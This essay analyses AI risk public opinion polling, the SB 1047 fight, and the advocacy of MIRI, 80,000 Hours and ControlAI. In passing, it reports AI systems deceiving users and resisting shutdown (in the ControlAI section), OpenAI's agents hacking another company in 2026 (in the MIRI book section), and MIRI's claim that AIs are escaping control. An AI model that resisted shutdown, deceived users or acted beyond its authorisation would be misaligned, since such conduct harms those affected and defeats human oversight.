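Four months before AIPI's poll, the British research firm Public First (2023) had asked 2,052 American adults a similar question about whether, given AI's potential risks and benefits, to accelerate its development, continue at "around the same pace as we do now", or slow it. Only 33% chose to slow it, while 39% preferred the same pace, 11% wanted to accelerate, and 16% did not know.

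Public First's middle option probably explains most of the gap. It let respondents say they were fairly content with the current speed. AIPI offered a choice between slowing down and speeding up, and contented people who have to choose will usually pick the answer that sounds safer. Public First's 33% and 39% add up to 72%, the same as AIPI's figure for slowing down. The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows how two groups with the same opinions could produce both results.

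The polls also differed in that one asked about acting "deliberately", which few people object to. Public First surveyed all adults, while AIPI surveyed only voters. Public First finished on March 19, a few days before FLI published the pause letter, whereas AIPI's respondents had seen months of news about AI and extinction, so some people may really have changed their minds.

Fox News later asked voters about AI's speed twice, about a month apart, first without a middle option and then with one. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In January 2026, three in ten voters chose the middle option, that the use of AI was moving at the right pace. The comparison is imperfect because Fox News first asked what to do and then asked how things were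 going.

| Poll | Choices offered | Slower, or too fast | Same, or about right | Faster, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow, continue at the same pace, or accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up | 82% | Not offered | 8% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Slow down, or develop and deploy more quickly | 72% | Not offered | 12% |
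| AIMS survey, 2023 | Too fast, fine, or too slow | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful, or rapid | 80% | Not offered | 20% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Too fast, right pace, or too slow | 60% | 30% | 6% |

Pollsters can also change the answers they get by presenting an argument first. In early April 2023, YouGov gave people a message in favor of a six-month pause before asking about it, and 69% supported the pause while 13% opposed it. In a follow-up about a week later, with modified questions, 58% were in support and 23% opposed. When the research group Rethink Priorities gave people messages from both sides, 51% were in support and 25% opposed. Support stayed above half each time, but the lead shrank from 56 points to 26. A question can also mention a drawback of moving fast, which would make most products unpopular. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only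 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that meant making mistakes.

### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to The American Prospect, it would have applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than anyone was then thought to have spent. These developers would have had to write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, but only if the developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices. Earlier versions would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to check compliance.

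The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the group that published the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill, and CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped draft it. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security California, campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. Later supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the state's service employees' union. Demand for the bill began partly with the field's own experts, though it attracted organizations with quite different priorities.

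Google, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047. So did eight Democratic members of Congress from California and, later, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The Prospect calculated that three of the eight, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in groups that opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

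### Three polls on one bill

At least six polls appeared before the veto, and most of their sponsors had taken a side on the bill. CAIS's lobbying arm reported 77% support in May. AIPI reported 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gives the highest figure, but that poll surveyed voters nationwide, not just in California. The Chamber of Commerce reported 28% support.

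Three of these surveys have enough published wording to compare. The first column comes from AIPI's July results, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The second comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by the Chamber's pollster. The third comes from *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI's results from a survey it worked on with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill.

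| | AIPI | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, 2024 | July 9 | August 9–12 | September 13–14 |
| Sample | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Margin of error | 5.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| How it described the bill | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken precautions | A new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and fines that could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars | Safety protocols, audits and certification for large models, a state board, and civil suits by the attorney general |
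| Supporters' argument | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Opponents' argument | Red tape would harm innovation and small developers, and supporters are "fear mongering" | Companies might leave and take jobs and investment with them | Harm to open-source AI could concentrate power in a few companies |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
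| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber used a push question, one whose wording steers respondents toward one answer. It gave only the opponents' argument and called the officials who would enforce the law "state bureaucrats". In the previous question, the Chamber had also told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The Chamber told the Prospect that the question's language came from the bill. The bill did provide for large penalties, but a startup would have had to spend over $100 million on training a model before any could apply. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill was surprised that such wording had produced only 46% opposition.

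AIPI's July wording was much fairer, though not neutral. Respondents learned that one side feared biological weapons and that the other accused it of fearmongering, which is more an insult than an argument. People had some reason to discount the 59%, and AIPI acknowledged in its release on the September poll that its earlier research had drawn criticism.

Ball's involvement makes that criticism much harder to sustain. He and Colson developed the questions together, and the opposing argument became one that a serious critic of the bill might make. Support was 62% overall, within the margin of error of AIPI's July figure, and 53% among Republicans. The joint poll establishes that a majority of likely voters in California supported the bill after reading a short description and an argument from each side, and that the Chamber's result came from its wording. The order of the arguments is unlikely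 to explain a 37-point lead, although the supporters' argument came last in the joint poll and the opponents' came last in July.

The poll doesn't show how firm this support was. When the pollsters gave longer arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also named prominent people and organizations in each camp, the split was 48% to 33%. Democrats moved most, from 68% support on the first question to 50% on the last, probably in part because Pelosi was among the named opponents and Musk among the named supporters. The three results are not strictly comparable because the later questions asked which side people agreed with, but they suggest that a well-funded public campaign against the bill could have pushed support below a majority.

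Answers about who should regulate AI were just as sensitive to wording. The Chamber asked whether federal or state policy was better for safe AI, and respondents preferred federal policy by 51% to 25%. In July, AIPI asked whether California should lead on regulation or avoid harsh rules, and 57% wanted it to lead while 16% wanted it to avoid harsh rules. Ball and AIPI asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted the state to take the lead while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Someone who wants a federal law but doesn't expect one soon could give the most common answer to all three questions.

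Newsom could veto a bill with 62% support partly because few voters were likely to punish him for it. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, but people tend to overstate how much a single issue affects their vote, especially just after answering a dozen questions about it.

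### Agreement and salience

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, as distinct from their opinion on it. In 2023, large majorities wanted AI regulated, but AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) notes that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important issue when Gallup asked. AIPI had acknowledged at its launch that AI was less salient than other topics, which it attributed to AI's effects having been moderate so far.

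Polls about a single subject tend to hide this. AIPI once asked 1,053 people how important AI regulation was, and 74% called it extremely or somewhat important. Most issues would do well on such a question, because respondents don't have to rank one issue against another. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with CAIS's statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the same survey, 68% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

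*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports a Public First poll that asked people about seven dangers, including AI. Major international war worried 79% of people, terrorism 78% and climate change 66%. AI worried 56%, ahead only of an asteroid strike. When people chose which of the seven posed a real risk of breaking down civilization within fifty years, AI came last, at 28%.

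Estimates of the chance of extinction are even less stable. Public First offered six ranges, and the median answer for the next hundred years was 1%. Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100 and got a median of 15%. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimates must be far below 15%, since they rank several other dangers above AI. Most people have probably never had a number in mind, so their answers depend on the options they are given.

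People also worry about AI risks other than catastrophe. In AIPI's first poll, voters were more concerned about AI being used to hack their personal data than about any of the six other risks listed. In Public First's survey, 44% named unemployment among the most important risks, 34% military robots, 31% misinformation and 30% an AI that tries to take over or destroy civilization. In 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which also supports media work on AI risk, found that existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI.

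These rankings support the elitism critique, but they are also awkward for some of the critics. In Public First's survey, bias built into AI (24%) and economic inequality (21%) both ranked below a takeover. If public concern decided the agenda, jobs would have come first in 2023, rather than extinction or algorithmic bias.

### American opinion in 2026

By 2026, most Americans were saying that AI was advancing too fast, even when they could choose a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 65%, 22% and 1% around the start of June. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults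 think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

The AIMS survey, which offered similar options, found 49% choosing "too fast" in 2023. The pollsters differ, but three separate results above 60% make a real increase likely. In that sense, AIPI's early claim has held up better than its numbers. People who choose "too fast" may want a moratorium, stricter rules for schools or just fewer chatbots, so the answer doesn't show support for a particular policy.

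The increase may be becoming partisan. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Two polls with different methods can't establish a trend, but between the two polls, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had pushed back against one because of competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The 22-point gap deserves watching because one reason the field had given for staying away from the public was to avoid a party split.

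About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation. Concern about control now extends beyond specialists, though "human control" could cover anything from preventing a runaway superintelligence to having a person check an insurance decision. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more direct question and found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In July 2023, AIPI had found 76% at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race. Fear of extinction, as measured by such questions, may therefore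 have changed little while dissatisfaction with the pace of AI grew.

AI probably matters more to voters than it did in 2023, mostly because of concerns about jobs and local data centers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building one locally, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Strong opposition is better evidence of salience than mild agreement with a national policy, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. Even so, health care costs, the deficit and inflation stood out when Pew asked about the country's problems in May, as *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation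 as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports.

### Whether a poll can change its sponsor's position

AIPI's August 2024 poll supported the position AIPI had already chosen, as sponsored polls usually do in such cases. Anthropic wanted to weaken several parts of SB 1047, and AIPI asked voters about each change. *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 69% wanted to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood before technology companies influenced it.

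Legislators then amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's objections. In September, 62% of likely voters supported the amended version, compared with 65% for the strong version in August. Because support was so similar, the August result is hard to read as a mandate for the strong version specifically. Voters probably supported the general idea of safety rules and had no firm opinion on the details. A month before Colson claimed a mandate, a third of AIPI's respondents had answered "not sure" when asked about the Frontier Model Division.

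None of the sponsors in this fight seems to have changed its position because of a poll. AIPI had decided what it wanted before its first survey. In its launch release, it noted that much of the public discussion was about jobs and said it would concentrate on preventing catastrophe instead. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI, a phrase that combines two things people may want separately. The result suited FLI's new superintelligence statement, but FLI had not promised to withdraw the statement if the result had been different. The closest any sponsor came to a concession was when AIPI let Ball help write its questions, which changed how AIPI measured support but not the policies it sought.

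It would be unfair to blame only advocates for this. Ball objected to the bill on its merits, and 62% support gives him no reason to think it wouldn't harm open-source AI. Likewise, a group that believes AI may kill everyone shouldn't drop the subject because voters care more about jobs. But a group that takes this view is using polls to persuade, and it can't also present them as a way for the public to set its priorities.

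The case that polls do represent people is that they include those who can't lobby lawmakers. Google could lobby Sacramento, and Andreessen Horowitz could hire a lobbyist with ties to Newsom. A hospital cleaner in Fresno could do neither, but her answer in a poll counted as much as anyone's. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a research review, argues that public opinion matters both for where AI policy should go and where it will go. Elections don't convey this opinion very well either, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

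Publishing full results also helps the public check the sponsor's claims. Because AIPI published its results in detail, outsiders know that its respondents worried most about hacking and that the 72 to 8 figure combines two questions. The Chamber withheld its full poll at first, and the wording drew criticism once a reporter obtained it. AI Impacts warns that some advocacy groups may decide whether to release a survey based on what it shows.

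Even a fair and fully published poll leaves people out. Ball and AIPI surveyed likely voters online and in English, in a state where millions of adults can't vote or mainly speak another language. AIPI was still polling likely voters in June 2026, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). Respondents can also answer only what the pollster asks. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. A pollster can record that he thinks AI is moving too fast, but he can't use the poll to propose a clause about trucks.

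## From research to public persuasion: MIRI and 80,000 Hours

MIRI and 80,000 Hours, two of the field's oldest organizations, spent most of their history addressing specific groups rather than the general public. MIRI recruited mathematicians to work on controlling a superintelligence, and 80,000 Hours advised promising graduates on which jobs to take. By 2026, most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Both organizations now urge ordinary people to contact their representatives. MIRI made the bigger change and explained it in more detail.

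### Private research, and losing faith in it

MIRI's original aim was the opposite of its current one. In a strategy update for 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong about this. From about 2003, MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and spoke mostly to people who might do that technical work.

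In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its new research would stay private by default, and that staff would release a result only when they expected a specific benefit to safety. He worried that a better understanding of AI could also help companies build more powerful systems, and he wanted researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether they could safely publish them. The policy made sense if MIRI was close to something both important and dangerous, but it also meant that outsiders could not check whether the work was any good.

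In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes the announcement's opening, where Yudkowsky says it is obvious that humanity won't solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

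MIRI turned to the public after it lost confidence in its own research. Bourgon gives no sign that the elitism critique influenced the change.

### The TIME article and the new priorities

Yudkowsky did not sign FLI's pause letter in March 2023 because he thought it asked for too little. Instead, he published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in TIME. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, which governments would enforce through an international agreement. He reasoned that if one country's data center could kill everyone, other countries had to be willing to destroy it. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* lists his call for military strikes on rogue data centers among the reasons he became controversial.

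The article reached far more people than MIRI's research ever had. It was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. Bourgon says the public and policymakers responded in a "pretty reasonable" way and were more receptive than he and his colleagues had expected.

He gives this as one of two reasons for changing course. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and slightly more hopeful that governments might act. In 2023, it therefore adopted the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. Bourgon described the communications work as "instrumental support" for the policy goal.

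People's reactions to the TIME article and to Yudkowsky's interviews helped convince MIRI that a halt was politically possible, but Yudkowsky had decided that a halt was necessary before most of those people had heard of him.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, disagreed with its new priorities in a note that MIRI published with Bourgon's post. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the longer run. She was defending a version of the inside strategy, and wanted technical arguments, backed by experiments where possible, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought these were scarcer than "public-oriented comms using philosophical arguments". She also expected more from a consensus among researchers than from major regulation within one to three years.

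### The 2024 communications plan

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote in May 2024 that MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier (most advanced) AI systems worldwide. She expected ordinary lawmaking to reduce most proposals to "ineffective compromises", and thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they truly believed their own children would die.

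In the meantime, Duleba asked for an "off-switch", meaning that governments and companies should prepare the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they later choose to. MIRI does not want to rule out superintelligence forever. She wrote that never building it would be tragic, but that humanity should wait until it knows how to build it safely.

The plan puts three audiences in order:

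1. *Policymakers and their staff*, who can enact the laws MIRI wants.
2. *The people who advise them*, especially those with a background in national security. Duleba did not expect to win over most officially recognized AI experts and did not think she had to.
3. *The general public*, because elected officials want to please their constituents and are more likely to regulate AI if constituents ask for it.

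The public's job, on this plan, is to put pressure on the policymakers at the top of the list. It does not have to like everything MIRI proposes. Duleba wrote that even unpopular measures benefit from being within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as politically acceptable. (Elsewhere she says that MIRI wants to shatter the window, not shift it.)

Duleba gave technically minded readers a different role. She wrote that MIRI wanted to keep arguing with them as a way of "putting ourselves on trial", and that "only technical audiences can do that". She thus came close to saying that the public could not change MIRI's demand for a worldwide shutdown. She has a point about whether an AI system would escape control, because assessing that takes expertise. But a shutdown would also deprive people of medicines, income and much else, and whether the added safety is worth those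 losses is the kind of question Cremer and Kemp did not want to leave to experts.

Duleba also said her team would not invest in grassroots advocacy, protests or demonstrations, because these did not suit its strengths and other groups were making progress with them. Some staff joined protests in their own time. The team would not build demos of frightening AI abilities either, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, it would be too late.

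### MIRI's defense of plain speaking

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying close to accepted opinion and saving up credibility. She refused for three reasons: many other organizations were already taking the pragmatic approach; audiences are tired of political performance and "know when they're being manipulated"; and a request as large as a worldwide shutdown would never succeed unless people heard the whole reason for it.

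Yudkowsky made a similar case shortly before his book came out. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he told Albergotti (2025) that people have long avoided sounding alarmist and that speaking out might put some off, but that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds". On this view, telling people plainly what you believe respects them more than working out what they are ready to hear and steering them towards it.

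People who hear MIRI's demand know what it is and can reject it. This is a good defense against a criticism that applies to the extinction statement and Ekō's petition, which someone could sign without knowing which policy the signature might end up supporting.

Duleba went further and said that many people at the pragmatic organizations privately agree with MIRI but water the message down in public. She named nobody, and the claim makes MIRI look good, which is reason for some caution. If it is true, insiders have been giving the public the version they thought it could handle, which is a worse form of elitism than bluntness.

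Plain speaking also has risks. A commenter on Bourgon's post worried that if alignment seemed to make progress within a few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that it could not switch to other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it thinks, and that if it is wrong, people should trust it less and trust whoever was right more. That position is honest, but it also puts other groups' credibility at risk, since much of the public may not distinguish one group warning about AI from another.

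MIRI respects the public as an audience for its honest opinion, but hearing an opinion is different from having a say in it. In its 2024 plan, MIRI asks supporters to find out where their friends "get stuck" and help them through, and to report how well its material works and where it falls short, but it does not ask what those friends would do about AI.

### The book

MIRI's largest effort to reach the public was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on September 16, 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (New York Times, 2025) described the book as a "distilled, mass-market version" of an argument that AI insiders had long heard from the two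 men.

The book reached a large audience. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising post that it reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views. Supporters ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and a retired three-star general. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January. Yudkowsky and Soares also met Senator Bernie Sanders.

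MIRI called journalists' reactions polarized. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe as well as ignored warnings, and that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". Kraus, writing for Lawfare, thought the argument depended on three unsettled questions.

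Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work and so has a stake in the dispute, gave a more hostile response. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum post that reproduces and annotates the company's essay, shows why the company chose to attack this book. Mechanize complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer, and said that the book came closest to one.

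The book's effect on opinion is much harder to establish than its sales. MIRI said that mainstream coverage now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that strangers and friends seemed more aware of it, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI also conceded that it was early to judge, and it was still looking for someone to measure which of its arguments worked. Dissatisfaction with the pace of AI rose between 2023 and 2026, but the book could have contributed less to this than AI's growing abilities or the incident in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

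MIRI's sources of money changed much less than its priorities, and few of the new readers seem to have become donors. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. At the end of that year MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, having relied until then on large gifts from 2020 and 2021. It aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who was already one of the field's two most important donors. MIRI's budget confirms the change in priorities. For 2026, it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which now included most of its governance work.

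### A march that needs 100,000 people

In 2024, MIRI ruled out investing in demonstrations, but the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* now has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because small marches "can send the wrong message". MIRI also suggests the pledge on its own page for people who want to help, after asking them to press their representatives for an international pause.

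In the forum post *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the designer of the march page argued that small protests aren't obviously worth the effort, but that a crowd of 100,000 would be different. The threshold is meant to keep people from spending time and money traveling to a small march, and to spare MIRI the embarrassment of organizing one.

By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged to march and another 1,896 had asked for updates. The pledges were about 1% of the target, even though the book was a bestseller. FLI's superintelligence petition has about 127 times as many names. The two demands are similar, so most of the difference probably comes from the effort involved. Signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes a day off and perhaps a flight. The march is also less well known. Still, the count suggests that many people who express support in polls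 and petitions might not turn up in person.

The wording may put some people off. One commenter on the designer's post had pledged despite disagreeing with the book's thesis, and suspected that the page's "we believe" passage discouraged others. The commenter thought more people would sign up if the page welcomed anyone who opposes building superintelligence, for whatever reason. At the end of May, the page still quoted the thesis in full. This is consistent with MIRI's refusal to soften its message, and is also a small test of whether supporters can change the terms on which they take part.

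MIRI has promised to put its effort into "other strategies" if the pledges never reach 100,000. The march would then be cancelled, but the demand would stand. MIRI's governance staff have already drafted an international agreement to accompany the demand. It would cap the scale of AI training, track the chips and ban some research.

In November 2026, MIRI tried advertising with *Do not accept*, a website and film that present the AI companies' plans as terms and conditions that the public never read. One term is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." Visitors can add their names at the bottom of the website to say that they do not accept. Bourgon explained the campaign by saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". rcc (2026) reports in *rcc's Shortform* that MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York.

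The forum user rcc liked the idea of a campaign but doubted this one. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, and some viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The film appeals to viewers' love for their families without explaining why superintelligence would threaten those families, so viewers have to visit the website for an argument. Someone replied that the film was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone.

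These criticisms are especially awkward for MIRI because Duleba said in 2024 that she wanted writers who restrict themselves to valid arguments. The website cites the 2023 extinction statement under the term "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". But the statement gives no probability, and people with very different estimates signed it. It does not support the stronger claim, though MIRI surely believes that claim.

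The form has an optional space where people can explain why they do not accept. If MIRI reads and publishes the answers, it will learn something it could not learn from signatures. MIRI does not indicate that the answers could change the campaign, and the form has no button for people who accept.

Since 2018, MIRI has changed its audience, its methods, and its immediate goal, which was to solve alignment and is now to halt development. Its underlying aim since about 2003 has been to keep a misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. The two men who led the private research also wrote the book.

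### 80,000 Hours and everyone else

80,000 Hours takes its name from the number of hours in a typical career. It wrote mainly for students and recent graduates who could choose between good jobs, and gave one-to-one advice to selected applicants. For AI, it steered them towards safety research and policy. Ahmed and her co-authors counted this career advising among the mechanisms that reproduce the field's priorities.

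The field's small size justified 80,000 Hours' narrow focus. Only about 300 people worked directly on AI safety in 2022, so one more capable recruit enlarged the workforce by about a third of 1%, while one more worried voter made no visible difference. Open Philanthropy, long the charity's largest donor, was also funding many of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended.

On November 25, 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, addressed people who would never take such a job. His *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin 2026) offers seven projects that he thinks millions of people can help with. He asks readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, post their views on social media, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. He says each person's effect is modest, but together the public could have an enormous effect, "probably even larger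 than that of the AI companies".

Wiblin argues that the public needs to give AI risk a higher priority. Large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but it isn't yet extremely important to them. Politicians fear public opinion, and especially being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If AI risk became one of a country's top two or three concerns, he thinks, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because the race depends on a few thousand experts and on enormously expensive machines at known locations. His emphasis on priority fits the polls better than a claim that the public still needs to be convinced of the danger. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former teacher who joined MIRI's communications team, also identifies apathy as the main obstacle.

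Wiblin also gives the public a task that insiders can't do. He says that unknown backers are paying for bots that flood social media with posts against regulation, and that journalists and officials may mistake these posts for public opinion. He argues that there are too few AI professionals to correct this impression, and that what matters is "showing what ordinary people think". But the people who answer his call will be those who already share his worry, so their posts won't give officials a fair sample of public opinion, and the AP-NORC poll would serve officials better.

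80,000 Hours has only partly changed, mainly in its audience and method. Wiblin offers the list as his own view. He begins by saying that switching to full-time work on the problem would be "fantastic", and he sees speaking up as useful partly because a listener might take such a job. While MIRI wants a halt, he would like the United States and China to agree to pace the leading edge of AI and develop superintelligence carefully.

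He says openly what he would do with greater public concern. If China refused to slow down, he suggests using persuasion, concessions and threats, and, as a last resort, having American cyber operatives sabotage Chinese AI projects. Someone who tells a senator that AI is moving too fast could easily oppose such sabotage. Greater public concern about an issue gives a government more freedom to act, but the choice of action falls to people who already have a plan.

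## Briefing lawmakers: ControlAI and testimony to legislatures

MIRI's 2024 communications plan put policymakers first among its audiences. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has pursued them more systematically than any other group in the field. Between late 2024 and May 2026, about three of its staff in Britain persuaded 125 lawmakers to sign a public statement. Voters elect most lawmakers to decide such questions, so their signatures have an authority that those on FLI's petition lack. But briefing politicians in private is a classic inside strategy, and ControlAI's main addition was to ask for a public signature at the end.

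### How a briefing becomes a signature

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, says the plan is to repeatedly meet everyone with a role in the democratic process, tell them about the risk, and ask them to act (Andrea, 2026). In Britain, the plan has four steps.

1. *Cold email.* Staff write to lawmakers of every party, most of whom have never heard of ControlAI.
2. *Briefing.* Usually two staff members explain why experts fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
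3. *Signature.* They ask the lawmaker to support a short statement, and ControlAI publishes the names of those who agree.
4. *Action in Parliament.* Staff help supporters with questions, speeches, debates, amendments and bills.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes briefing UK lawmakers as one of ControlAI's policy advisers. Of her 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 42% were for members of the elected House of Commons, 35% for members of the unelected House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many of the lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so.

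The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took a bigger risk. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". But new signatures slowed from roughly eight a month to five. ControlAI passed 100 in about a year, according to The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025), then added about 25 in the five months to May 2026. Speeches and questions in Parliament may still have multiplied, since by then ControlAI was asking its supporters for those too.

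When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and the warning proved wrong. García Martínez says she needs far more evidence to reconsider a core message than a side issue. That rule is sensible for a campaigner, but it also means that lawmakers had little chance of changing the central message. They did change how she presents it. After one interrupted her explanation to ask what a single politician could do about the problem, she started suggesting practical steps much earlier.

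### What lawmakers signed, and who paid

The text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first closely follows the 2023 extinction statement and says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialized AI for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls for the British government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

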